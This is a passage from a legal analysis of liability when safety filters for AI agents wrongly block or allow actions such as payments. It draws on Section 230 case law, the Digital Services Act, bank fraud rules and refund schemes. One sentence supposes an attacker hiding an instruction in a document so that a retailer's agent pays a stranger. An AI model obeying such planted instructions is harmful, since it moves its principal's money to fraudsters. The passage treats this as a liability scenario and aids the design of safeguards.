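California's unfair competition law offers outsiders little compensation, because private claimants can generally obtain only a court order or the return of money they paid. The RNC couldn't get an order because, by its own account, the problem had stopped in October 2022. In an earlier ruling, the trial judge also found that Gmail's users suffered no substantial injury, since they could open their spam folders at any time. The retailer would have a good answer, because nobody can take up a deal after its deadline.

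### Stratton Oakmont and Section 230

Even an outsider with a good claim may lose in the US because a federal statute protects filtering. Congress passed it in response to a 1995 case in which an online service became liable because it had tried to remove offensive posts.

Prodigy was an online service with at least two million subscribers. An anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for libel. A court had ruled in 1991 that a rival service, CompuServe, was not responsible for a publication on its network because, like a library, it had little control over the contents. Stratton Oakmont argued that Prodigy was more like a newspaper.

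In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court found that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control exposed it to greater liability than services that didn't moderate. Prodigy had published content guidelines, used software to screen posts for offensive language, and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. It argued that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. Ain also rejected the concern that services would stop moderating, because he expected customers to pay more for a moderated service, which would cover its extra risk.

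EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, describes the result in a court brief as the "moderator's dilemma". A company that moderated some of its users' posts took on a duty to police the rest, while a company that moderated nothing did not. Congress answered in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Subsection (c)(1) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which covers harmful posts that the service missed. Subsection (c)(2) covers material that the service blocked, and has two limbs:

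- **Limb A** protects a provider or user of an online service that voluntarily and in good faith restricts access to material it considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable".
- **Limb B** protects a provider or user that gives others the technical means to restrict access to such material. It does not mention good faith.

Subsection (c)(1) would give a vendor little protection over the allowed payment or the allowed deletion, because nobody would be suing the vendor as a publisher. A vendor facing a claim over a blocked action would rely on subsection (c)(2), especially limb B.

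### How far courts have taken the protection

The first appeal about limb B and security software was the Ninth Circuit's *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango gave people free videos, games and music if they installed a program that displayed advertisements. Kaspersky's security software treated the program as malware. According to Zango, people who tried to download it saw a warning, clicked "Allow", and were then told that access was denied. Zango sued for interference with its contracts, trade libel (false statements that damage a business) and other wrongs.

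The court held that Kaspersky was immune from all of these claims. Section 230 protects an "interactive computer service", a term that includes suppliers of filtering software if they enable multiple users to access a server. Kaspersky met that requirement because its customers' computers connected to its servers for updates. It was immune even if customers couldn't override a block, because they had chosen to install Kaspersky and could switch to another product.

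Zango had not argued in time that its program wasn't objectionable, or that limb B contains an unwritten good-faith requirement. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a company could abuse such broad immunity to block competitors, perhaps without its users knowing.

Ten years later, the Ninth Circuit faced that problem in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). The trial judge had dismissed Enigma's lawsuit because he understood *Zango* to let Malwarebytes block anything it considered objectionable. The appeals court reversed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Congress wanted to encourage competition between filters, so immunity does not cover a company that blocks a rival's program to suppress competition. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because she found no such exception in the statute.

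The majority also rejected Enigma's narrower reading, under which "otherwise objectionable" covers only sexual or violent material. The court thought that Congress probably meant the phrase to cover unwanted content it couldn't foresee in the 1990s, and that spam and malware could qualify.

*Enigma* matters to filter vendors that also sell other products for agents. Suppose a model provider sells a payment tool, and its safety filter begins blocking agents that use a competitor's tool. If the competitor could plausibly allege that the filter was protecting the provider's sales, the provider could not use Section 230 to get the case dismissed at the start. The furniture maker has no such argument, because the filter vendor gains nothing when the furniture maker misses a sale.

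#### The spam-filter suit

Google had mixed success with Section 230 in the RNC's lawsuit. In August 2023, Judge Daniel Calabretta held that limb A protected Google. He found that Google could reasonably consider mass marketing emails objectionable even though the recipients had once signed up for them. The main dispute was whether Google had acted in good faith. The RNC cited a study in which Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican campaign emails as spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic ones. But the study found no reason to think this was deliberate, and Outlook and Yahoo marked Democratic emails as spam more often than Republican ones.

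The RNC tried again, now alleging that the monthly problem had stopped as soon as it sued. In July 2024, the same judge found that this timing made bad faith plausible, so limb A no longer justified dismissing the case. He also refused to apply limb B, because Google appeared to be making at least some of the filtering decisions itself rather than just giving users the tools. The RNC still lost because its claims failed under state law, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that result without mentioning Section 230.

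Goldman, in *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*, criticises the 2024 ruling because spammers can always make up a claim of bad faith. Goldman also notes that Google won without immunity. For most mistaken blocks, Section 230 may therefore affect how quickly a case ends more than who wins it. Enigma's claims have been in court since 2017, and the legal costs may exceed what a small outsider could recover.

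### Does Section 230 cover an agent's actions?

To use Section 230 against the furniture maker, a vendor would have to argue that a statute about online content also covers a payment. Its case is strong on some of the statute's terms and weak on others.

#### Is the vendor a covered service?

The vendor has a good argument that the statute protects it. Its customers' systems send every proposed action to its servers, so it is much more closely connected to them than Kaspersky was through its occasional updates. The statute covers software that can "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content", and a filter allows or disallows tool calls. The furniture maker could reply that agents are not the "users" Congress had in mind, but *Zango* rejected the argument that a user must deliberately seek access, and the retailer is a user in any case.

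Which limb applies is less certain. In *Zango*, the court found that Kaspersky supplied the technical means, as limb B requires, even though it decided what counted as malware. Under the 2024 Google ruling, a company that makes the filtering decisions itself may not qualify for limb B. A filter that applies the retailer's own rule, such as a ban on payments to new accounts, fits limb B under either ruling. If the vendor's AI model judges each payment without a rule from the retailer, the vendor would have to rely on *Zango*, which has more authority than the Google ruling because it binds trial judges in the Ninth Circuit.

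The retailer could also claim protection if the furniture maker sued it in tort, because limb A covers users as well as providers.

#### Is a payment "material"?

The vendor would argue that a tool call is text, and that blocking it makes that text unavailable to the payment system. A spam filter likewise stops a message before it reaches its destination. In *Zango* and *Enigma*, the blocked material was software, so "material" isn't limited to things that people read or watch.

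The furniture maker has the better argument. The retailer wanted to transfer money, not to gain access to any material, and the furniture maker lost a sale, not an audience. Congress was mainly concerned with children and pornography. If every electronic instruction were material, the statute could protect a faulty system that refused to unlock a door or open a valve. How well the word fits depends on what the filter blocked:

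| Blocked action | Does the filter restrict access to material? |
|---|---|
| Opening a web page or installing a program | Yes, much as in *Zango* |
| Sending an email | Probably, because a spam filter does something similar |
| Making a payment | Doubtful, because the message matters only as an instruction to move money |
| Deleting a file | Hardly, because the block keeps the file available |

A software developer whose harmless program the filter blocks may therefore have less chance of compensation than the furniture maker, at least on this point. The care home's resident also has a problem, because the blocked call for help was a message and subsection (c)(2) makes no exception for physical injury. A court would probably try to avoid granting immunity in that case, most obviously by holding that an ambulance call isn't objectionable.

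#### What is "otherwise objectionable"?

The vendor can rely on the word "considers" in the statute, because limb A protects a provider that considers material objectionable even if the provider is wrong. A payment to a fraudster is at least as unwelcome as spam, and the filter classified this payment as fraudulent. If immunity depended on the filter being correct, it would not protect companies when the filter makes a mistake, which is when they need it.

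The furniture maker would reply that the words describe what material contains, whereas an agent filter often checks whether somebody authorised the action. Whether a $40,000 deposit is acceptable can depend on whether the finance director approved it. The payment instruction might be identical either way, so it is hard to call the instruction itself objectionable. This argument is strongest when the filter blocks a payment for exceeding a spending limit, and weaker when it blocks one because the invoice looks forged.

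Good faith could matter as well. An honest misjudgement would satisfy limb A, but if the vendor had known for six weeks that its filter was rejecting every payment to a particular bank and had done nothing, the furniture maker could plausibly allege that the vendor was no longer acting in good faith.

A court would probably apply Section 230 to filters that block web pages and downloads, but probably not to those that block payments. The vendor would also struggle to use Section 230 as a defense against its own customer. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue Yahoo for allegedly breaking a promise to remove fake profiles of her, although subsection (c)(1) barred her negligence claim. By similar reasoning, a vendor that promised the retailer it would hold no more than 1% of genuine payments should have to keep that promise.

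### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union protects companies that moderate voluntarily, but also gives rights to the people whose content they block. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers companies that transmit or store information for others. These companies are generally not liable for users' illegal content if they meet certain conditions, such as acting promptly once they know about it. Under Article 7, a company doesn't lose this protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith, so the Act avoids the *Stratton Oakmont* problem.

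Article 7 does not protect a company that removes something by mistake. Instead, the Act regulates how companies make and review these decisions:

- A hosting service that restricts a user's content as illegal or against its terms must normally explain why. It must give the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automated means.
- An online platform must let the user complain free of charge for at least six months. It must reverse the decision without undue delay if the complaint is justified, and it can't leave the complaint entirely to software.
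- The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding.

Small companies are generally exempt from the second and third duties. A user who suffers loss because a company broke any of these rules can seek compensation under EU and national law.

In the US, the RNC had to guess why its emails went to spam, and Google offered several explanations that the RNC's contractors disputed. A duty to give reasons would make such a dispute easier to resolve and help a claimant tell an honest mistake from a deliberate block. The EU imposes this duty, but the RNC might not have benefited from it even there, because the duty is owed to users of the service and the RNC was not one.

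The Act probably doesn't apply to the blocked deposit either. A filter vendor that receives a proposed payment, checks it and returns an answer is not storing information at a user's request in the way that a hosting service does. The duty to give reasons extends to restrictions on payments, for example when a video site stops a creator's earnings, but only if the site objects to content that the creator supplied. The retailer's filter objected to a bank transfer. (If the retailer's bank had blocked the transfer, payment law would apply instead.)

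Some agent filters, such as auto mode, already give reasons without being legally required to. A reason helps the retailer only if someone who can release the payment reads it before five o'clock. The Act's complaint procedure works for a deleted post, which a platform can restore a week later, but a week after the blocked payment, the furniture maker has sold the shipment to someone else.

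## What does payment law say when fraud screening errs?

Banks screen payments with software that, like an inline safety filter, wrongly blocks some and wrongly allows others. Unlike filter vendors, banks are subject to statutes that determine in advance who bears many of the resulting losses. A bank may have to refund the full amount of a payment it wrongly allows, regardless of its contract, but it usually owes little more than interest when it wrongly blocks a business's payment.

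### Article 4A and the bank's security procedure

In the US, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs electronic transfers by businesses. If a thief steals a company's password and orders a transfer, the company's bank ordinarily bears the loss and must refund the money with interest. The bank can shift the loss to the company if it meets the conditions in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, the current New York text of the rule:

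- the bank and the company had agreed on a security procedure for checking that payment orders really came from the company;
- the procedure was a "commercially reasonable" way to prevent unauthorised orders;
- the bank followed the procedure, and any agreed restrictions on payments, and accepted the order in good faith.

A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by considering what the company asked for, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure doesn't have to be the best available. Even if it was reasonable, the company can recover its money by proving that the thief did not get in through the company's staff, systems or information.

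#### High risk scores that nobody read

In May 2009, thieves used an employee's login details to order six transfers totalling $588,851 from the account of Patco, a small construction company in Maine. Ocean Bank's software gave every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Patco's normal payments had scored between 10 and 214, and the fraudulent ones scored between 563 and 790. It also listed risk factors, such as an unrecognised computer and an unusually large amount. Nobody at the bank reviewed the scores or called Patco. The bank eventually blocked or recovered $243,407, which left Patco with a loss of $345,444.

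A score above 750 was supposed to make the software ask extra security questions. But in 2008 the bank had lowered the payment amount that also triggered those questions from $100,000 to $1, so Patco's staff typed the answers every time they paid anyone. This gave any malware on their computers many chances to record the answers. A thief who had them could pass the only check that a high score triggered.

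In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit held that this procedure was not commercially reasonable. The court relied on the bank's failures in combination. The bank had made the answers easier to steal, and when its software flagged probable fraud, it neither reviewed the payments nor alerted Patco. The court dismissed Patco's negligence claim because Article 4A already sets the standard of care, and did not decide whether Patco had failed in duties of its own. The bank later settled, reportedly for the whole remaining loss plus interest.

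Ocean Bank in effect ran its risk scoring in detect-only mode, and nobody read the alerts. Two of the fraudulent payments scored 720 and 563, far outside Patco's normal range, but a rule that blocked only scores above 750 would have let both through. The bank's online agreement, much like a filter vendor's, limited the bank's liability to gross negligence and six months' fees. Article 4A doesn't let a bank use such a term to escape the article's rules on security procedures.

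#### The customer that refused a control

BancorpSouth, a bank in Mississippi, offered its business customers dual control, which required a second employee to approve each transfer. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers and sellers, declined and signed a waiver. In November 2009, Choice Escrow read about a new scam and asked whether the bank could block transfers to foreign banks. The bank said it couldn't block only foreign transfers and again recommended dual control. The company refused because one employee was often alone in the office. In March 2010, a thief who had infected an employee's computer sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

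In the Eighth Circuit's *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), Choice Escrow bore the entire loss. The court found dual control suitable for the company because one employee could enter a transfer in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon. It rejected the argument that a person must check every payment for irregularities, a practice the bank called impracticable with about 400,000 checking-account customers.

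The company also argued that the bank had not acted in good faith, because the transfer's memo line referred to equipment, which an escrow company rarely buys. The court rejected this argument because the bank's employees saw orders only after the software had cleared them, and their job was to route the money. It reasoned that when an agreed procedure is fully automated, there is less room to argue that the bank applied it unfairly. The court also let the bank pursue its legal fees under an indemnity in the contract.

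The two decisions are consistent because Ocean Bank did not act on a specific warning about each payment, while BancorpSouth had no such warning and had twice offered a control that would probably have stopped the theft.

#### When the customer's own agent sends the order

Neither decision would help the hypothetical retailer recover the $400,000 that its agent paid to a fraudster. The retailer had authorised the agent to pay invoices, and the agent sent the order. Article 4A's security procedures verify who sent a payment order or detect errors in its transmission or content, and a forged invoice raises neither problem in the usual sense. The bank would therefore have a strong defence even if its fraud screening was poor.

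The retailer would have a slightly better case if an attacker had hidden an instruction in a document and made the agent pay a stranger. It could argue that it never authorised the agent to make that payment. The bank would reply that the order came through the retailer's login and passed the agreed procedure. If the procedure was reasonable, the retailer would probably still bear the loss, because the attacker had used a system that the retailer controlled. If the payment was highly unusual for the retailer and the bank's software had flagged it, the retailer would cite *Patco*.

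American consumers are covered by a different federal statute, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days generally loses no more than $50. This protection also applies only to unauthorised payments, so it usually doesn't cover someone who was tricked into sending the money.

### Refunds for people who were tricked into paying

English law used to leave most of these victims without a remedy too. In *Philipp v. Barclays Bank* (2023), a fraudster persuaded a customer to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to question an instruction that the customer herself had clearly given. The court said the position is different when the instruction comes from a customer's agent, such as a company director, and the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that the agent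 is defrauding the customer. The bank must then make inquiries before it pays. Nobody yet knows whether an English court would extend that duty to an AI agent under an attacker's control, but the risk to the customer is much the same.

#### The UK's shared refund

Since October 7, 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The rule covers transfers within the UK by individuals, very small businesses and small charities. The victim's bank pays the refund and recovers half of it from the bank that received the money. If a customer loses £10,000 and the bank deducts the maximum excess of £100, the customer receives £9,900 and each bank pays £4,950.

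Banks must reimburse up to £85,000 per claim and may choose to pay more. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the regulator originally set the limit at £415,000 and lowered it after industry pushback. Banks don't have to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud, was in a genuine dispute with a seller, or was grossly negligent. The gross negligence exception doesn't apply to a customer whose vulnerability made the scam harder to resist.

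Under the UK rule, unlike Article 4A, a bank has to pay even if its screening was excellent. The victim doesn't need to know which software the bank used, how it scored the payment or whether anybody read the alert. This avoids a lot of argument about logs, but it also makes a careful bank pay for scams that no bank could reasonably have spotted.

In the 18 months to March 31, 2026, banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in reimbursable cases, according to the latest figures from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days. Overall, they rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, but Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026) found that one firm used this exception in more than a quarter of cases, while others never used it.

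Frontier Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the rule for the regulator, also estimated that scam losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. It compared payments between October 2024 and June 2025 with those between April and December 2023. The firms with the most fraud beforehand had the largest reductions, which supports the idea that the new liability was a major cause. Reimbursement rose from 54% to 65% of all confirmed scam losses, including those outside the rule. Frontier found that stronger controls had slowed some payments, but saw little evidence of wider harm.

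UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It says its figures differ from Frontier Economics' partly because Frontier Economics counted scams when the victim paid, while UK Finance counts them when the bank closes the case. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) puts APP losses in the first half of 2026 at £316 million, up 22% on a year earlier. That sum matches the 18-month refund total only by coincidence. Victims did receive the refunds, and losses probably did fall at first, but the fall may not have lasted. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site, the regulator planned to open a formal consultation on changes in December 2026.

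The retailer would probably be too large to qualify. A family might qualify if a fraudster deceived one of its members. The position is less clear if the fraudster deceived only the family's AI agent, because the rule is about people who were deceived into paying, and the family might not have known about the payment. The Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, plans a framework for AI agents in finance that will cover delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

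#### Singapore's list of duties

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 16, 2024, assigns the whole loss from a phishing scam to one party. In these scams, a fraudster uses a fake message and website to steal a customer's login details and then empties the account. Investigators check the bank's conduct first, and the bank bears the full loss if it broke any duty listed in the framework. If it did not, but the telephone company failed in its duty to block fraudulent text messages, the telephone company pays. If both companies performed their duties, the customer bears the loss.

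The duties are unusually precise. Since June 2025, for instance, banks have had to watch for transfers that remove more than half the balance of an account holding at least S$50,000 within 24 hours. When this happens, the bank must either block further transfers until the customer confirms them, or notify the customer and hold those transfers for at least 24 hours.

A bank can program a rule like that, and an investigator can check from the logs whether it worked. But a fraudster can also read the rule and steal S$39,000 without triggering it. The framework doesn't cover victims who knowingly sent the money themselves, for example to a fake investment, so Singaporean customers have less protection than British customers against many common scams.

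#### The European Union's old and new rules

Under current EU law, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or more if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. No general EU rule requires banks to refund customers who were tricked into approving a payment.

Since October 9, 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before the customer approves a transfer in euros. If a bank fails to check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the customer. If the bank warns of a mismatch and the customer pays anyway, the customer generally bears the risk. Businesses that submit payments in batches can opt out of the check. A company that lets an agent pay hundreds of invoices at once may find opting out convenient,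 but it would lose a useful control and a possible claim against its bank.

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would go further. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but its rules do not yet apply. Under that agreement, a bank would have to refund a customer defrauded by someone impersonating the bank, provided the customer reported the fraud to the police and the bank. A bank that lacked proper fraud controls would be liable for the resulting losses. An online platform that was told about fraudulent content and did not remove it would have to compensate the bank.

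The rules for wrongly allowed payments compare as follows:

| Rule | Payments covered | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| US, Article 4A | Unauthorised business transfers | Bank, unless it followed a reasonable procedure in good faith |
| UK, since October 2024 | Transfers that individuals and very small organisations were tricked into making | Sending and receiving banks, half each, up to £85,000 |
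| Singapore | Unauthorised payments after phishing | Bank if it broke a duty, then telephone company, then customer |
| EU, current | Unauthorised payments | Bank, apart from up to €50, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| EU, agreed but not yet applicable | Also payments to fraudsters posing as the bank | Bank, with a possible claim against an online platform |

### When a bank fails to make a payment

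The leading American case on a missed payment involves a ship called the *Pandora*. In 1972 Hyman-Michaels, a scrap-metal dealer in Chicago, chartered it at a very low rate to carry steel to Brazil. Market rates soon rose, and the owner wanted to end the charter. It tried that October, when a payment arrived late, but arbitrators let Hyman-Michaels keep the ship.

On April 25, 1973, Hyman-Michaels asked its bank to send the next $27,000 to the owner's account in Geneva. The money was arguably due the following day. The bank sent the instruction by telex to Swiss Bank, which was supposed to make the final transfer. Swiss Bank's machine received the message, but nobody found out what happened to the message after that. The owner cancelled the charter on April 27. Hyman-Michaels told its bank to keep trying, and the two banks spent days looking for the lost telex. When Swiss Bank tried to pay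 on May 2, the owner's bank refused the money. This time the arbitrators reluctantly sided with the owner.

A trial judge ordered Swiss Bank to pay $2.1 million, nearly all of it for lost profit. The Seventh Circuit reversed that award in *Evra Corporation v. Swiss Bank Corporation* (1982) (Evra was Hyman-Michaels's new name). Judge Richard Posner applied the principle of *Hadley v. Baxendale*, the case of the delayed mill shaft, although Evra and Swiss Bank had no contract. Swiss Bank had been careless, but it did not know when the payment was due or how valuable the charter was, so it could not judge how much to spend on better machines, more staff or insurance. Evra did know, and could have avoided the loss by paying a few days earlier or sending a second payment as soon as it learned of the problem.

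Posner relied on an earlier Illinois case about a man who wired $200 to a friend to bet on a horse. Western Union misdirected the money, and the horse won. The man could not recover the $1,450 he would have made, because the company did not know what the money was for.

#### Why Article 4A excludes lost profits

Article 4A, completed in 1989, is stricter than *Evra*. Under the New York State Senate's *Liability for Late or Improper Execution or Failure to Execute Payment Order*, a bank that pays late owes interest for the delay. If the transfer never goes through, the bank owes the customer's expenses and lost interest. The customer can recover consequential loss, such as lost profit, only if the bank expressly agreed in a written or electronic record to cover it.

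The drafters rejected the idea that a customer could make its bank liable by warning it about a deadline, a possibility Posner's reasoning had left open. Their official comment, reprinted in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), explains that the staff who process transfers are not the right people to weigh such a risk against the price of the service. It adds that considering each warning individually would make a fast, cheap system slow and expensive. It quotes a banking industry brief arguing that no bank would handle a transfer for $3.25 if it might owe millions, but notes that a bank might accept more liability for a higher fee.

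A bank has no duty to accept a payment order unless it expressly agreed to do so, according to the New York State Senate's *Liability and Duty of Receiving Bank Regarding Unaccepted Payment Order*. If the retailer's bank, rather than its filter, had held the $40,000 deposit for a week, the retailer could therefore expect very little. A week's interest on $40,000 at 4% is about $31, while the lost deal was worth $400,000.

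Article 4A makes one notable exception, for the recipient's bank. Suppose the furniture maker's bank had received and accepted the retailer's deposit. If the furniture maker then demanded the money and explained what it would lose without it, and the bank still refused to pay, the bank could owe that loss. The bank would have a defence if it could prove a reasonable doubt about whether the furniture maker was entitled to the money. The drafters accepted liability based on notice here because a person at the bank had received a specific demand and could respond to it.

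American consumers have a stronger claim than businesses when a bank fails to make a transfer. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank that fails to make a consumer's transfer on time, as the account terms require, can be liable for the damage it causes. If the failure was an honest error, the consumer can still recover proven losses. But account terms often let the bank hold a payment it suspects is fraudulent.

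#### The blocked deposit and the *Pandora*

The retailer's blocked payment closely resembles the one in *Evra*, where a modest payment failed to arrive on time and the sender lost a very profitable deal as a result. But the filter vendor's position differs from Swiss Bank's in several ways.

| | *Evra* | Blocked payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $27,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss claimed | $2.1 million | $400,000 |
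| What went wrong | Bank lost the instruction | Filter mistook the payment for fraud |
| Contract with the defendant | None | Yes, with an exclusion of lost profits |
| What the defendant knew | Who was paying for which ship | Possibly the deadline and the deal |
| Chance to repair the mistake | Several days | A few hours, if the filter notified anyone |

Article 4A would not protect the vendor, because the vendor isn't a bank receiving a payment order. The vendor could still rely on *Evra* and borrow the drafters' argument about price. If in a year the retailer pays $60,000 and its agent proposes 100,000 actions, each check costs 60 cents, much less than the $3.25 in the banks' brief.

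The drafters' argument about individual assessment applies less well to the filter. They assumed that nobody would read a payment order and consider what might follow if it failed. A filter examines each action individually, and some platforms also send it the user's messages. If the purchasing manager had written, "Pay this by five or we lose the furniture," the vendor's software may have received both the deadline and the reason for it. That information would probably still come too late for a contract claim under *Hadley*, but the vendor could no longer argue that its system could not tell an urgent payment from a routine one. A well-designed filter could use the deadline to decide how quickly to alert a person.

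The retailer's conduct would matter as much as Evra's did. A court would have little sympathy if the retailer had the invoice on file for three weeks and left the payment until the last afternoon. But if it had paid on the first possible day and the filter had held the payment without notifying anyone, its case would have little in common with Evra's.

### Legal protection for holding a payment

A bank that must refund scam victims has a reason to hold suspicious payments. The UK and Australia both allow some delay, but set conditions that protect customers whose payments turn out to be genuine.

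#### The UK's four-day delay

A UK bank must normally complete a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, it has been allowed until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day. It may use the extra time only to contact the customer or someone else who can help, such as the police, and only for as long as it needs.

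The bank must also tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what the customer can do to help, unless the law forbids this. If the delay makes the customer incur interest or charges, the bank must pay them. For example, a family whose genuine house deposit arrives two days late could recover a £60 late-payment charge, but the regulation does not expressly entitle them to compensation for losing the house.

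#### Australia's safe harbour

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 contains a safe harbour for companies that disrupt a suspected scam while they investigate it. The government chose banks, telephone companies and certain digital platforms as the first industries for the framework. Once the framework covers a company, a customer or an outsider can't successfully sue it for a mistaken block if the company meets all these conditions:

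- it had reasonable grounds to suspect a scam;
- it acted in good faith and complied with the framework's other rules;
- its action was proportionate to the suspected activity and to the information it could reasonably be expected to have;
- it acted while it was still investigating, and within 28 days of first having those grounds;
- it promptly reversed the action once it found that the activity was not a scam, if reversal was reasonably practicable.

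Suppose a bank's software flags a small builder's transfer to a new supplier. Holding it for a day while somebody calls the builder would probably be proportionate, but freezing all the builder's accounts for three weeks, so that it couldn't pay its staff, probably would not. If the builder proved on Tuesday that the supplier was genuine and the bank didn't release the money until Friday, the bank would have trouble arguing that it had acted promptly.

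The Australian safe harbour is much more demanding than America's Section 230, which doesn't require a supplier of filtering tools to show that its block was proportionate or that it corrected a mistake. Under the Australian conditions, the customer loses the right to sue but gets a quick investigation and a quick release in return. A customer whose deadline passes during a proper investigation still bears the loss.

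### Which of these rules would work for agent filters?

Commercial reasonableness would be a useful test for filters because it doesn't require perfection. A court would consider what the deployer's agent normally did, which settings the vendor offered and what similar companies used. Suppose the retailer had never paid this supplier more than $60,000, and the filter gave the $400,000 invoice a very high risk score but let it through. The retailer would be in Ocean Bank's position if it had chosen to receive alerts and didn't read them, and the vendor would be in that position if its software had failed to act on its own score. The parties could write this test into their contract, and a court could ask similar questions in a negligence case.

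A judge in a case about an agent's filter would have less to rely on than the judges in the bank cases did. Both *Patco* and *Choice Escrow* drew on guidance that federal banking regulators had published in 2005, and in *Choice Escrow* the parties agreed that it supplied the right standard. For agent filters, a judge would have vendors' manuals and a few published tests, whose results vary greatly with the workload. UK banks differ widely in how they use the gross negligence exception, which suggests that vague standards can also produce uneven results.

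The rule on refused controls would transfer more easily. If a vendor recommends that a second person approve every payment above $10,000, and the retailer declines in writing because approvals take too long, the retailer should bear a loss that the control would probably have prevented. But the vendor must have actually offered the control. Patco's bank argued that customers could have signed up for email alerts, and Patco replied that it never received notice of them and could not find the right tab on the website. The court left that dispute unresolved. A vendor would have a similar problem if it relied on a setting buried in an administrator's menu. A retailer that keeps a default nobody explained, such as allowing an action when the filter answers late, has not refused a control.

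The offer also has to suit the customer. In *Choice Escrow*, the court examined the company's staffing before deciding that dual control was practical. A vendor couldn't protect itself by offering only to block every payment, because no retailer could do business that way.

A contract could also borrow Australia's condition about prompt correction. The vendor might owe nothing for an honest mistake if its filter notifies the retailer within ten minutes and releases the payment as soon as an authorised employee confirms it. If the filter misses either step, the vendor would owe an agreed sum. The time limit would need to be much shorter than Australia's 28 days or the UK's four, because the retailer's deposit was due the same afternoon.

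The UK's equal split of refunds between banks would be hard to copy for AI agents. The UK can require the split because both banks use the same payment system, report to its operator and answer to a regulator. A model provider, a filter vendor and an agent platform may be in three countries and have no contract with one another. Nobody could order them to contribute without legislation, and a small vendor might not be able to pay. Legislators would also have to decide which companies must contribute, because a single agent action may involve five or six suppliers rather than just a sending bank and a receiving bank.

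Payments are also easy to value because a court can read the sum from the order. Banks can sometimes recover part of the money too, as Ocean Bank did with 41% of the stolen transfers. If a law required filter vendors to refund half of every loss they wrongly allowed, the vendor would owe $200,000 for the retailer's fraudulent payment. To set the refund for the client's deleted database, someone would first have to decide what the records were worth, whether the client could rebuild them and how much business it lost in the meantime.

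## Does liability discourage companies from using filters that block?

A company that must pay for wrongful blocks but not for wrongful allows has a financial reason to leave blocking off. The law sometimes puts a deployer in that position, mainly when the harm falls on outsiders who can't sue or on clients whose contracts limit their claims. But surveys about older security tools suggest that companies run them in detect-only mode because false alarms interrupt people's work.

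### How likely must harm be before a filter should block?

Suppose the retailer's agent proposes to pay an invoice for $400,000. If the invoice is fraudulent and the filter allows the payment, the loss is $400,000. If the invoice is genuine and the filter blocks the payment, the delay costs $20,000. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is harmful, *H* the loss if the filter allows a harmful one, and *B* the loss if it blocks a good one. On average, allowing the payment costs *pH* and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when

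*p* > *B* / (*H* + *B*).

Here the threshold is $20,000 / $420,000, or about 4.8%, so the filter should block this payment even if there is a 90% chance it is genuine. A high share of mistaken blocks is therefore less alarming. At the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode, about 70% of blocks could be mistakes, but the other 30% would be harmful actions, which is far above the 4.8% threshold.

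The company that sets the filter may not bear all of either loss. If it bears a share *a* of *H* and a share *b* of *B*, it saves money by blocking only when

*p* > *bB* / (*aH* + *bB*).

| Who decides | Share of *H* it bears | Share of *B* it bears | Blocks when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that bears both losses in full | 100% | 100% | 4.8% |
| Retailer that recovers $60,000 from its vendor | 85% | 100% | 5.6% |
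| Retailer that pays with a client's money and caps its liability at $60,000 | 15% | 100% | 25% |
| Company that bears 15% of both losses | 15% | 15% | 4.8% |
| Company immune from claims over blocks | 100% | 0% | 0% (blocks everything) |
| Retailer whose vendor refunds every fraud loss | 0% | 100% | 100% (blocks nothing) |

If the retailer pays invoices with a client's money, a $60,000 liability cap in their contract raises its threshold for blocking a payment from 4.8% to 25%. Suppose a payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Allowing it costs $40,000 on average and blocking it costs $18,000, so the filter should block it. But the retailer would bear only $6,000 of the $40,000, so it saves money by allowing the payment. A cap tends to have this effect because it reduces the company's liability for large losses but not for small ones. If the company's share of the losses from wrongly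 allowing and wrongly blocking payments fell equally, the threshold would not move, although the company would have less reason to pay for an accurate filter.

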